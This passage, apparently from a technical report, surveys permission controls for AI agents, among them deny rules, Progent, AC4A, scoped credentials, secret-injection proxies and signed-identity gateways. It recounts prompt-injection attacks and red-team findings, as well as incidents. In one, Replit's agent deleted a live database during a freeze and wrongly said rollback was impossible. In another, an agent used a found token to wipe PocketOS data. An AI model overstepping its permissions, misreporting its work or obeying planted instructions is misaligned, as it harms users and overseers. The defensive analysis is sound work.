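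Claude Code is cautious when a match is uncertain. If a file path is a symbolic link, a deny rule applies when either the link or its target matches, but an allow rule applies only when both do. When Claude Code can't parse a command, it asks the user for approval. Even with these precautions, a text pattern can't catch every form of a command. Docker says its own rules help prevent accidents but should not serve as a boundary against an untrusted agent.

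### Denials that users cannot override

A company that doesn't want each developer to decide which rules apply to Claude Code can have an administrator deploy managed settings, which override user settings, project settings and command-line options. An allow rule can't override a denial set by someone else, so a developer can't lift a managed denial. She can add her own denials, which block calls even if the project allows them.

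Administrators can make Claude Code ignore permission rules from every source but their own. They can also disable the mode that skips permission prompts. Anthropic recommends that mode only for isolated environments, since it skips the prompts even for writes to Claude Code's own settings folder.

A project written by a stranger can also include rules for the agent. Claude Code applies a project's deny and ask rules immediately, because they only restrict the agent. It does not apply the allow rules until the user agrees to trust the folder, so downloading a repository does not by itself give the agent new permissions.

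Deny rules have one exception. Users can install an add-on, called a mod, that answers permission checks. A mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses if the machine has no managed settings and the user hasn't signed in through a company plan. If the machine has managed settings or the user has signed in through a company plan, the denial stands by default. A company that relies on deny rules therefore has good reason to deploy managed settings, even if its developers already have sensible rules.

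Docker's global rules are stored in the user's configuration file and apply to every agent she runs, including those whose configuration she downloaded. An agent's author can't override the user's denials, but the user can edit them, so they don't protect a company from its own staff.

### Refusing by default

The last line of the algorithm matters most when nobody is watching. Asking the user works while the developer is at her desk, but an agent that runs overnight has nobody to ask. Docker handles this with what it calls safety modes. Its program labels each call as safe, destructive or unknown, and the mode determines what happens if no rule matches:

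| Mode | Safe | Destructive | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | ask | ask | ask |
| Balanced | run | ask | ask |
| Restricted | run | refuse | refuse |
| Autonomous | run | run | run |

The restricted mode is for unattended work. It treats an unknown call like a destructive one, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. Claude Code has a comparable mode that refuses any call it would otherwise ask about.

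Refusing by default also blocks legitimate work. *AgentDojo*, a widely used benchmark, gives agents office and banking tasks and plants an attacker's instructions in the data they read. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports a test on the benchmark's banking tasks in which a gateway refused payments to anyone not on a list of known payees. Without an attack, task completion fell from 100% to 80% on both models tested, because the list blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee. The gateway stopped seven calls that served the attacker, but no attack succeeded with or without it. The percentages are rough because the test used only 20 pairs of tasks and attacks. Still, paying a new supplier is ordinary, and any fixed list of payees will block it.

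### Commands that need special treatment

Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, give examples of high-risk actions that include financial transfers, changes to infrastructure, software deployments and the disclosure of protected information. Docker's sample rules deny administrator commands and forced deletion of whole folders. NVIDIA would not let even the user approve an agent's edit to its own configuration. Applying the same reasoning more widely suggests these defaults:

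| Class of command | Reason for concern | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Running as administrator | It can remove the limits that other controls rely on. | Refuse. |
| Changing the agent's own rules | It can give the agent any other permission. | Refuse, and have a person edit the file by hand. |
| Disabling or deleting logs | It hides what the agent does next. | Refuse. |
| Reading or exporting secrets | A password works for whoever holds it, and nobody can recall a leaked copy. | Refuse export, and require approval to read a named secret. |
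| Irreversible deletion | Nobody can undo a mistake. | Refuse in production, and allow in folders that a build recreates. |
| Production deployment | An error reaches customers immediately. | Require approval of the exact version. |
| Granting roles | The new permission can outlast the task. | Refuse for the agent itself, and require approval for anyone else. |
| Payments | The payer may never recover the money. | Allow within limits, and require approval above them. |

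Refusing a command outright makes sense when it can disable other controls, for example by making the agent an administrator or editing the permission file. An agent doesn't need to do either to fix a failing test. Commands that alter or delete logs should also be refused, because investigators depend on logs when the other controls have failed.

Secrets are hard to protect with rules on actions alone. In Claude Code, a deny rule on a file of passwords covers the built-in file tools and familiar commands such as `cat`, which prints a file. It doesn't cover a script that opens the file directly, so the developer also needs a sandbox that makes the file unreadable.

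When an agent deletes something, the location matters more than the command. Even if a general rule allows `find`, a program that searches for files, Claude Code still has to ask before using the program's delete option. Anthropic suggests allowing one exact command instead, such as one that empties the build folder. The developer's tools can recreate anything in that folder, but rows in the production database may exist nowhere else.

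Deployments and new roles are often legitimate, so somebody needs to take responsibility for them. Wu and colleagues point out that an action may change between its approval and its execution. For example, a manager might approve a deployment to the test server, and the agent might then change the destination. In their design, a program decides whether to allow an action only after every detail is final. If the decision is favourable, the system can issue a single-use permission for that exact action, and it checks current conditions again when the agent uses the permission.

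Wu and colleagues tested the single-use rule by making 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same permission, and repeated the test 100 times. Exactly one attempt succeeded in each run. The test used a small prototype for financial transfers. Its designers work for a security company and do not claim the prototype is ready for production.

Payments can often go ahead without approval because a program can easily check the amount and the payee. A sample permission file from Uchibeke limits payments to $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 per day. These limits cap the loss from a bad payment, but they don't guarantee that a payment is sensible.

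### Progent: rules written for each task

A fixed list of rules permits too much for some tasks and too little for others. Shi and colleagues give the example of a tool that sends email. An agent needs it to send Alice an update, but not to summarize the user's unread messages. In the second case, an instruction planted in one of the messages could lead the agent to email the user's data to a stranger. Their system, Progent, therefore has a language model write a new set of rules for each task, and an ordinary program enforces them.

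Each rule names a tool, states whether to allow or forbid it, and gives conditions on its arguments. A rule for the developer might allow the agent to push only if the branch name begins with `fix-`. When the agent calls a tool, Progent takes the rules for that tool and checks the forbid rules first. The call runs only if

- no forbid rule has conditions that the arguments meet, and
- at least one allow rule has conditions that they do meet.

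Progent blocks everything else by default. It can respond to a blocked call by stopping the agent or consulting the user. In the experiments, it returned an explanation so the agent could try another approach.

The model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before it sees any outside content. After each tool call, it decides whether the policy may need to change without seeing the result, so an instruction planted in the result can't influence that decision. If a change seems necessary, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy. A planted instruction could mislead it at this step.

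Progent deals with this risk by comparing the two policies mathematically. Let *A(P)* be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* permits. A new policy *P′* is a narrowing if

*A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*.

Progent checks whether a new policy expands the agent's permissions by using an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. The solver looks for a call that the new policy permits and the old one doesn't. If no such call exists, Progent applies the new policy automatically. If one exists, the change is an expansion and requires approval, even if the new policy also removes other permissions.

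Shi and colleagues illustrate the process with a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The list asks the agent to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the policy must expand to allow tools for reading email and posting to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, a new policy limits posts to that name. This change narrows the policy, so nobody has to approve it. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Even if the instruction fools the model into proposing a rule for sending email, the solver detects the expansion and the approver can refuse it.

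Between approvals, the agent's permissions can shrink but never grow, which Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. This property does not ensure that the first policy was right. Progent assumes that the user's request is honest, but in Anthropic's February exercise the employee himself pasted the attacker's instructions into the agent. A model that wrote the first policy from that prompt could have permitted the theft.

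An organisation can add fixed rules that take priority over the generated ones, so any call the fixed rules forbid stays forbidden. When the fixed rules don't mention a call, Shi and colleagues' algorithm consults the task's policy, which may allow it. This contradicts their claim that the combined policy permits only calls that the fixed rules permit.

### Progent's test results

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios. They measured how often attacks succeeded and how often the agent completed the user's task, using OpenAI's GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the policies. They report that Progent maintained task completion. Suresh and Gao later ran Progent's published code on AgentDojo and found a substantial drop:

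| Measure | Source | No defence | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, AgentDojo | Shi and colleagues | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Successful attacks, ASB | Shi and colleagues | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| Tasks completed without an attack, AgentDojo | Suresh and Gao | about 81% | 68.0% |
| Tasks completed under attack, AgentDojo | Suresh and Gao | 73.6% | 59.6% |

The low attack rates are not evidence that the solver's approval step works, because Progent automatically approved every expansion in the main experiments to simulate a careless user. Most of the protection came from the first policy, which cut the rate of successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5% without any updates. When a careful reviewer checked the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few to check.

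Suresh and Gao attribute the lost tasks to policies that allowed only the argument values the model had predicted, which blocked legitimate calls with other values. They also report a lower attack rate for their own system, AgentCap, than for Progent. Since AgentCap let 5.1% of attacks through with GPT-4o, their result for Progent must have been well above 1.0%. Part of the difference may come from two attacks that Shi and colleagues had excluded, in which the attacker steers the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel.

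Suresh and Gao were testing a rival system and ran each condition once. They also wrote AgentCap's rules by hand after reading descriptions of the benchmark's tasks, while Progent had to generate its rules as it ran. Their comparison is therefore weak evidence that AgentCap is better, but it casts doubt on the claim that Progent's protection has almost no drawbacks.

A policy written for one request can also fail on the next. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) reports a test of Progent in sessions with two requests and no attack. The agent completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions when the first request's policy stayed in force, and in 41 when each request got a new policy. In a conversation, Progent therefore needs a new policy whenever the user asks for something new.

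*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent doesn't address attacks on what the agent writes to its user, that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that malicious tool results may cause an update to loosen the limits. The solver protects against this last problem only if somebody refuses the bad expansion. When Shi and colleagues attacked the update process while approving every change, the attack success rate rose only slightly, which suggests that the policy-writing model resisted most of the attacks.

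### The Open Agent Passport

The Open Agent Passport takes a simpler approach, with limits that an operator sets in advance. Uchibeke, whose company develops it, describes the passport as a signed file that lists an agent's capabilities and their limits. Before each tool call, a program checks that the passport is active, that it includes the required capability, and that a policy exists for that kind of action. It then compares the call's arguments with the limits. If any check fails, or the authorisation service is unavailable, the program refuses the call. A decision typically takes 53 milliseconds on the company's servers, excluding the time to reach them. The specification also lets the program send a call to a person for approval, but the March 2026 version could not yet do so.

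The first test was a public contest in which people tried to talk a banking agent into making transfers. Under permissive rules, 74.6% of attempts succeeded. At the hardest level, the passport gave the agent no ability to make payments. None of the 879 attempts at that level succeeded, and a $5,000 prize went unclaimed. The result shows that the software enforced a total ban, which is much easier than separating good payments from bad ones.

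In a more informative test, *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) replayed 4,371 attack attempts from the contest against 14 models, with and without the check. At three of the levels, the agent was allowed to pay only approved recipients. Without the check, 140 of 76,842 runs ended in a payment to a forbidden recipient. With it, none of 69,297 did, although 25,370 of those runs still included a payment to an approved recipient.

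Without the check, forbidden payments occurred in about 0.2% of runs, so the models resisted most attacks on their own. Of the 140 failures, 67 came from a single contest session. In 112 of the 140, the attacker forged a message that made it look as if the bank had already verified the recipient. The check ignored the conversation and compared the actual recipient with the approved list, so the forgery didn't affect it.

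Every request in this test came from an attacker, so the test doesn't measure how much legitimate work the passport would block. A fixed list of recipients would also stop the kind of first-time payment that failed in the aiAuthZ test. AgentCap avoids this by checking where a payee's name came from. It accepts a new payee named in the user's request, but rejects one named only in an untrusted document. In Suresh and Gao's tests on AgentDojo with the newer model GPT-5.4, this and AgentCap's other rules cut the attack success rate from 33.2% to zero, while task completion under attack stayed at about 75%. Someone must still label the trusted sources correctly, and some of the attacks that succeeded with GPT-4o used fields that the policy had left unlabelled.

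These results come mainly from tools with well-defined arguments, such as a payment tool that takes a recipient and an amount. A coding agent often works through a shell, where the only argument may be the text of a whole program. Progent can match that text against a pattern, but the pattern can miss other forms of the same command, as Claude Code's shell rules can. If the developer's agent deletes production rows through a script, the tool call may contain only the script's name, in which case a fixed rule can't detect the deletion until it reaches the database.

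## Permissions on assets: files, databases, secrets and services

A permission has to specify the target as well as the operation, because deleting every row in a table is routine on a test database but disastrous on the production one. The best place to check the permission is at the target. A database with its own access list checks every query it receives, including those from scripts the harness didn't check.

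In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, an administrator could create an account for the agent and give it a single right:

```
GRANT SELECT ON orders TO agent;
```

The agent can now read the orders table. If it tries to delete an order or read another table, the database rejects the request because nobody has granted the agent those rights. This protection works only while the agent uses its own account and doesn't find a password on the laptop for an account with more rights.

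### An instruction is not a permission

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, a platform for building and hosting apps. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze meant to prevent any change to production. According to SaaStr, Lemkin's company, the agent also kept changing code after eleven warnings in capital letters. The freeze and the warnings were instructions to the model, and the agent's database connection still had permission to delete data. SaaStr had not realised that the development version of its app used the same database as the live one.

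Many of the details come from Lemkin's posts and from the agent's explanation. The agent's explanation, including its claim that it had panicked, is poor evidence. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he then recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did confirm that an agent working in development had deleted production data. He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

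A case from April 2026 is better documented, because Railway, the company hosting the database, published its own account. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* identifies the customer as PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, and the agent as Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. The agent was working on something unrelated, decided a deletion would help, and used an access token it had found on the user's machine. The token was valid, so Railway's system carried out the request.

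Several protections were missing. Railway offers tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment within a project, but this token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab admits that the set-up process did not make the right choice obvious. Deletions made on Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours, but those made through its API took effect immediately. The deletion also spread to the backups, which then looked unavailable. PocketOS's founder reported that the backups were gone and that the outage lasted 30 hours, though Railway later recovered all the data.

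Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions through the API now have the same 48-hour delay. The company also delays deletion of the backups. A delay helps even when a mistaken request has every permission it needs. A token limited to a test environment would have stopped this request.

### How narrowly a permission can apply

An asset ACL can set its limit at any of several levels:

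| Level | Example for the developer's agent | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole service | It may connect to the database server. | Every database on the server |
| Database | It may use the test database only. | Every table in the test database |
| Table | It may read production orders. | Every customer's orders |
| Row | It may read the one order that breaks the test. | Every field of that order |
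| Folder | It may write in the project folder. | Every file in the folder |
| Single argument | It may restart a server only if the server's name is on a list. | Restarts of the listed servers at a bad moment |

Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do, but someone has to write more of them and keep them up to date. A folder permission also needs a mode. In Claude Cowork, read-only suits reference documents and read-write suits a project the agent is building. Read-write without deletion lets an agent edit the letters in a folder but not delete them. The agent can still overwrite their contents, so the user needs backups. Anthropic lets companies restrict which folders their staff may share. OpenAI's Windows sandbox sets comparable limits through access lists on the folders.

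Separating test from production is a coarse control, but it prevents the most damaging mistakes. Replit's *Development and production databases* describes how the company now does this. The agent can create and change tables in the development database. It can't change the production database, and can read it only through a read replica, a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date.

The agent's changes can still reach the production database when the user publishes her app, because Replit then copies over any changes to the development database's structure, such as a removed column. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for her approval. The separation also covers only databases that Replit manages, so a user who connects another database has to protect it herself.

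A limit can also disappear between the policy and the credential that is supposed to carry it. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a credential for sending mail in general. The mail service checks the credential, finds it valid and would just as readily deliver the summary to Bob. Let *A* be the set of effects the user approved, and *E* the set that the credentials and checks actually allow, described in the same terms. The user's limits survive only if

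*E* ⊆ *A*.

PocketOS's token failed this condition by a wide margin, since no task had called for the power to delete everything in the account.

### From a tool call to the permissions it needs

Before a program can enforce permissions on assets, it has to work out which assets a tool call will touch. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) presents a system that does this for both programming interfaces and web pages. The system attaches a limit to an asset once, whereas Progent has to repeat the limit for every tool that can reach that asset.

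The developer of each application arranges its resources in a tree. A calendar's tree might run from years to months to days. A permission pairs a place in the tree with an action, so permission to read `Year(2026)::Month(June)` covers every day of that month. When the agent makes a call, AC4A proceeds as follows:

1. It intercepts the call and passes the function's name and arguments to a *permission function*, which the application's developer has written.
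2. The permission function returns the permissions that the call needs. A request for events between 1 and 31 January 2024 needs permission to read January 2024.
3. For each action in that list, AC4A takes the resources the call needs and subtracts whatever the agent's existing permissions cover.
4. If nothing remains, the call runs. Otherwise AC4A blocks it and shows the user what is missing.

Let *N*ₐ be the resources the call needs for action *a*, and *H*ₐ all the resources the agent may use for that action. The call runs only if

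*N*ₐ ⊆ *H*ₐ for every action *a* that it needs.

Suppose the developer's databases had such a tree, and she gave the agent every right over the test database but only read access to production orders:

| Call | Permission needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Empty the test orders table | delete, `Database(test)::Table(orders)` | runs |
| Look up production order 1042 | read, `Database(production)::Table(orders)::Row(1042)` | runs |
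| Delete production order 1042 | delete, `Database(production)::Table(orders)::Row(1042)` | blocked |
| Look up a production customer | read, `Database(production)::Table(customers)` | blocked |

Each application also supplies its own subtraction, and an error there can let a forbidden call through. To be safe, a subtraction must keep every part of the need that the permission doesn't cover. It may keep more, but then it will block some legitimate calls. Sharma and Grossman call a subtraction safe if it never returns anything outside the original need. This condition is too weak, because a subtraction that always returned nothing would meet it and approve every call for which the agent had any permission at all.

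AC4A cannot check the permission function either. If the function reports that a call reads only January when it reads until mid-February, AC4A enforces the wrong limit. Sharma and Grossman's sample function for a calendar chooses the action by looking for words such as "create" or "update" in the name of the call, and treats every other call as a read. If the calendar had a function called `delete_event`, the agent could use it with read permission.

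On web pages, a configuration file links parts of the page to permissions, and AC4A covers the forbidden parts with a dark box before the agent sees the page. Anyone can write such a file, and Sharma and Grossman made one for Outlook Calendar without Microsoft's help. But a redesign of the page can make the file out of date, and because the file works as a denylist, any part it doesn't mention stays visible.

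The evaluation consists of two case studies. In the first, an agent could play tic-tac-toe freely but needed permission to view or delete the history of past games. The second was a flight booking that involved Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. An agent with permission to read June's calendar couldn't read July's or add an event on 29 June. It could search for flights, but it needed a new permission to book a particular one and another to read the credit card. The same permissions worked whether the agent used APIs or a browser.

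Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests by hand and report no error rates. The case studies therefore show that the mechanism can work on a realistic task, but not how often developers would get the mappings wrong, which Sharma and Grossman consider the main practical limitation. AC4A also has no simple way to express a condition such as "purchases under $200". Its permissions last until the user removes them, so an agent allowed to change one calendar event could later delete another on the same day.

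### Finding the real target before checking it

The name used in a call doesn't reliably identify the asset the call will affect. Replit uses the name `DATABASE_URL` for the database connection in both of its environments, but it refers to the development database while the user is building and to the production database once the app is live. A rule that allowed deletions in `DATABASE_URL` could therefore allow an agent to delete development or production data, depending on where the command ran. The checking program has to look up the actual database before applying the rule.

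File paths raise the same problem, because a symbolic link inside a shared folder can lead to a file outside it. Anthropic warns that a program must therefore follow the link before it checks whether the path is allowed. If it checks first, the path appears to be inside the folder and passes, and the link then takes the agent to the file outside.

A correct permission decision can become wrong if the target's name refers to something different by the time the operation runs. Zhou and Zhang describe ZTAC, a system for confining coding agents, which identifies the target before deciding whether to allow an operation, then confirms at the moment of use that the operation reaches that same target.

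### Filtering records before the model reads them

An agent that answers questions for a whole company may search the company's records through one account with access to everything. If a search returns a confidential record and the agent is supposed to keep it from the person asking, the company is relying on an instruction again. A safer search leaves out whatever that person may not read before any text reaches the model. For a user *u* and a set of records *R*, the model should receive only

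{ *r* ∈ *R* : *r* matches the query and *u* may read *r* }.

*Authorization of Knowledge-base Agents in an Intent-based Management Function* (2025) applies similar checks to agents that help manage mobile networks. The system authorises each query to its knowledge base separately and denies access by default. Permission to access one resource does not give an agent access to others.

Filtered records can still reveal information about the ones left out. Sharma and Grossman mention an agent that may read this week's calendar but not next week's. If an event this week is marked as weekly, the agent can infer that it will also happen next week. Filtering by the user's rights also does little when the user may read everything. Replit's agent can show its user the newest rows of a live table, so the separation that protects production data from changes doesn't stop the model from reading that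 data. Limiting where the data goes next requires other methods that track it through the agent's later steps.

### Secrets the agent never holds

An agent that can read a password or an access key can use all the rights it carries, as happened at PocketOS. *Secret injection* lets an agent use a service without ever having the key:

1. The real key stays in a store outside the sandbox.
2. The agent receives a placeholder, which no service accepts as a key.
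3. The agent puts the placeholder in its request, where the key would normally go.
4. A proxy outside the sandbox checks the request, replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request to the service.

An attacker who tricks the agent into revealing its credentials gets only the placeholder. But the proxy has to send each key only to its own service, or the agent could make it send the key to someone else's server. The proxy also has to decrypt the agent's traffic to replace the placeholder with the key, and Claude Code's built-in proxy does not decrypt traffic.

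Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials in her computer's keychain, outside the virtual machine, and gives the virtual machine a more limited token for the session. Railway now encourages customers to use a tool server that leaves no tokens on the disk. The server's tokens are short-lived, and the user chooses which workspaces and projects they cover. In SUDP, another system that Zhou and Zhang describe, a custodian program holds the credentials and carries out an operation only if it matches the description the user approved.

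Secret injection prevents theft of a key but not its misuse. If PocketOS's token had been behind a proxy that checked only the destination, the agent could have sent the same deletion request with a placeholder, and the proxy would have added the real token. The key still needs narrow permissions, or the proxy needs rules about what the agent may do with it.

### Approved destinations

Network destinations are assets too, and permission to reach one may need further limits. Claude Cowork's list of approved domains included Anthropic's own API, because the product can't work without it. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in a user's shared folder could lead Claude to upload the user's other files through that API to an attacker's account. The proxy allowed the traffic because the domain was approved, and nothing checked whose account would receive the files.

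Anthropic concluded that approving a domain is more like granting every function the domain offers than like filtering destinations. It fixed the flaw with a second proxy, which intercepts traffic to the interface and passes on only requests that carry the session's own token, so requests with somebody else's key are blocked. Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. Because the proxy is there, code that took full control of the virtual machine might be able to get around it.

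The hypervisor and the other long-established isolation tools held up, but the proxy Anthropic had built itself failed. A company that writes its own list of approved domains can reduce the same risk by also specifying the account and the permitted operations.

### Five layers of checks at Microsoft

Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, describe how Microsoft combines many of these permissions for more than 20 agents that help run the network equipment in its data centres. A request has to pass five layers, and any one of them can refuse it:

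| Layer | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Membership of an approved group | The agent may use the system at all. |
| Tool | Access to a service | It may query the network map but not the devices. |
| Function | A single operation | It may look up a device but not change its settings. |
| Parameter | The values in the request | It may not name a production environment. |
| Context | Current conditions | It may act only during an open incident, on at most ten devices. |

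Most refusals came from the parameter layer. Malik and colleagues point out that without it, an agent with permission to query devices could list the company's entire network. The wording of a limit also matters. One of their sample rules stops a role from changing any environment whose name begins with `prod-`, which would miss a production environment with a different name. Another lists the only data centres that a role may query, so the role cannot query a new one until somebody adds it.

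Microsoft lets the team that runs each service write the rules for it, which makes sense because that team knows best which operations are dangerous. After Microsoft adopted this arrangement, the median time to change a policy fell from 5.3 days to 0.8. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes every team knows enough about security to write correct rules.

The resulting access matrix treats agents more strictly as the systems become more critical:

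| | Telemetry | Corporate and development systems | Core platform | Devices through a proxy | Devices directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human operator | read, write | read, write | read, and write with temporary extra rights | read and write with temporary extra rights | emergencies only |
| AI agent | read, write | read, write | read | read | none |
| Workflow engine | read, write | read, write | read, write | read, write | none |

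An agent that finds a fix for a critical system hands it to a *playbook*, a fixed procedure that engineers have written, reviewed and tested. Riskier actions need more approval. Reading requires only standing permission. Configuration changes require extra rights that expire within eight hours, and an agent can obtain them only through a playbook. Writing to production requires approval from several people, and an agent can't start that process. Playbooks remove the danger of an improvised command, but an agent can still choose the wrong playbook or run one at the wrong time.

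Malik and colleagues report that the system they tested had no unauthorised writes in eight months, blocked all 47 attempts at privilege escalation, and wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. They were evaluating their own company's system, and the count of unauthorised writes excludes any harmful write that the rules allowed. The scale of the test is uncertain, because the paper's abstract mentions thousands of operations a day and its results give 450.

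Each agent at Microsoft works with the permissions of the person who gave it the task, further restricted by its own role. That person must have an active session, so when an incident happens at night, the agent may have nobody's authority to act on.

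## Signed identities and delegated authority

Microsoft can limit each of its network agents by role because its system identifies both the agent making a request and the person who gave it the task. Every access list depends on this kind of identification. For example, a database can give a contractor fewer rights than a developer only if it can distinguish their requests. Some engineers therefore want to establish which agent is making a request, whom it is working for and who gave the instruction before they apply any rule.

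On the developer's laptop, the agent works for the person who types its instructions, but when a company puts an agent in a group chat, other people can type instructions too. A request to clear out old data might come from the developer, from a contractor in the same channel, or from a document the agent has just read. The wording can be identical, so a rule based only on the action must allow or refuse the request regardless of its source.

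NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published in 2026, draws on six months of testing by its AI Red Team. The agents tested ranged from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time. The most common weakness was a lack of control over who could use the agent. Several agents held individual employees' credentials but answered anyone authorised to use the company's internal network. The testers could misuse those credentials through the agent, and could often extract them for use elsewhere. The agents regularly complied when testers claimed to be administrators or to be debugging them. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to attack.

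NVIDIA gives no counts. Most of the agents it tested were connected to chat services, where an agent probably has more potential users than on a laptop. NVIDIA advises companies to restrict each agent to named users and to match its permissions to those of whoever is instructing it.

An agent's permissions have to match those of the person instructing it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives a hypothetical example of an agent that installs security updates on company devices. A malicious employee outside the IT department asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, and nothing checks whether the employee's do. The agent is a confused deputy, with more authority than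 the person instructing it.

### What a signature proves

Anyone can write "I am the owner" in a message to a model, but a signature lets an ordinary program check the claim. The sender's software combines the message with a secret key to produce a short tag, and the check fails if somebody changes the message or makes the tag with a different key.

A valid signature shows that somebody with the key signed this exact text, but not that the key's owner wrote or understood it. In Anthropic's February exercise, the employee pasted the attacker's prompt himself, so his signature on it would have been valid. A signature also can't show that the agent's next action follows from the signed message. After reading the developer's signed request, the agent may open a package's documentation and obey an instruction planted there.

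A developer's signing key has to be stored where her agent can't access it. If the agent can read the key file, it can sign requests in her name. She could keep the key on a separate device that prompts her to confirm each signature.

Signing methods also differ in who can rely on the result. With a public-key signature, the signer keeps a private key and everyone else checks the signature with a matching public key, so only the private key's holder could have signed. HMAC, which takes less computation, uses one secret key that the sender and the checker share. The checker can trust an HMAC tag, but an outsider can't rule out that the checker made it. This matters if an employee and a company later dispute who ordered a deletion.

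Mutual TLS, in which agents and services present certificates to each other at the start of every connection, is a good way to establish who is connecting. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends it so that no sender can later deny a request, but it can't prove afterwards which end sent the request. TLS protects the data with keys that both ends share, so, as with HMAC, either end could have created the message. Public-key signatures on individual commands would provide that proof, and the guidance separately recommends signing commands.

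### How aiAuthZ checks a request

The gateway aiAuthZ, whose list of known payees blocked a legitimate payment in a banking test, also verifies who sent each message. It runs on a separate host that the agent has no credentials for, so a manipulated agent can't read the users' keys or rewrite the rules.

When the developer asks for the failing test to be fixed, her software computes the tag

*t* = HMAC(*k*; *u*, *s*, H(*m*), *n*, *τ*),

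where *k* is her secret key, *u* her user identifier, *s* the session, H(*m*) a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the message, *n* a random number for one-time use, and *τ* the time. According to *aiAuthZ*, the gateway then handles her request as follows:

1. It rejects the message if the time falls outside a window of 300 seconds, if the tag doesn't match, or if it has seen *n* before.
2. The first valid message ties the session to her. If another user sends a message in the same session, the gateway rejects it.
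3. Her latest valid message becomes the active message for a limited time. The harness must include that message's identifier with every tool call.
4. For each call, the gateway looks up the active user in its own records and ignores any claim by the harness about who the user is.
5. It checks whether the user's role (owner, member, guest or system) may use the tool. In the supplied configuration, it refuses tools that the policy doesn't mention.
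6. It checks the arguments, including file paths, web addresses, recipients and the size of any write. It then applies a rate limit.
7. It records the decision and returns a verdict before anything happens.

The one-time number, or *nonce*, stops an attacker who captures the developer's signed message from replaying it to reactivate her authority. The gateway can delete a nonce once the message's time window has passed, because it would then reject the message for its old timestamp anyway. If a company runs several copies of the gateway, they have to share one list of used nonces, or an attacker could replay a message to a copy that hasn't received it.

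The audit record is a chain. If *r*ᵢ is the *i*th record, its hash is

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, *r*ᵢ).

Changing an old record breaks every later link. Someone with full control of the database could still recompute the whole chain, so the operator has to store a copy of the latest hash somewhere that person can't alter. The records contain fingerprints of the messages' contents, not the contents, so the gateway can erase the contents of old messages for privacy without breaking the chain.

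These controls govern only the calls that go through the gateway. When the designer connected two agent harnesses and left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and bypassed the gateway. Administrators have to disable the overlapping tools or make the gateway the agent's only route to the network. Secret injection at the gateway gives stronger protection, because a call that bypasses the gateway has no password.

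### How much identity adds

The attack scenarios came from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email, chat, files and a shell. *aiAuthZ* classifies seven of the study's eleven cases as identity or authorisation failures and two as resource exhaustion, and treats the other two as outside its scope.

In the largest test, 15 models faced eight such scenarios, with five runs of each. The models that completed the test made no dangerous call in any run of 38% to 100% of the scenarios. The most expensive model managed this in only half. The gateway blocked every dangerous call from every model. As the paper acknowledges, this follows from the set-up, because the gateway treated the caller as a non-owner and the policy reserved the dangerous tools for owners. The test does show that the protection doesn't vary with the model. A classifier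 that looks for harmful content flagged only four of the eight attacks, since the others looked like ordinary requests.

A comparison of reduced designs says more about the value of identity. It covered the nine cases in scope:

| Design | Cases blocked |
|---|---|
| Identity of the sender, roles and argument rules | 9 |
| Argument rules only, as in the Open Agent Passport | 4 |
| Delegation tokens only, as in the Agent Identity Protocol | 0 |

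In the five cases that argument rules missed, the attacker posed as somebody else and asked for a tool with legitimate uses, such as the shell. A rule that doesn't check who is asking would have to forbid the shell to the owner too. The new system's designer rebuilt the rival systems' rules instead of running their code. The Agent Identity Protocol's score of zero is unsurprising because its tokens are meant to work alongside a separate policy engine. The cases also suit the new system because its designer built it with this kind of attack in mind.

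Identity checks did not help in the banking test because the planted instruction ran in the real user's session. The gateway attributed the request to the right person, so only the list of payees could block it. The developer's agent has the same problem when it reads a malicious package description. Signed messages are therefore most useful for agents that take requests from several people, and much less useful for an agent with one user who lets it read untrusted text.

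A decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds, but a gateway on another machine adds the time needed to exchange messages with the agent.

### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

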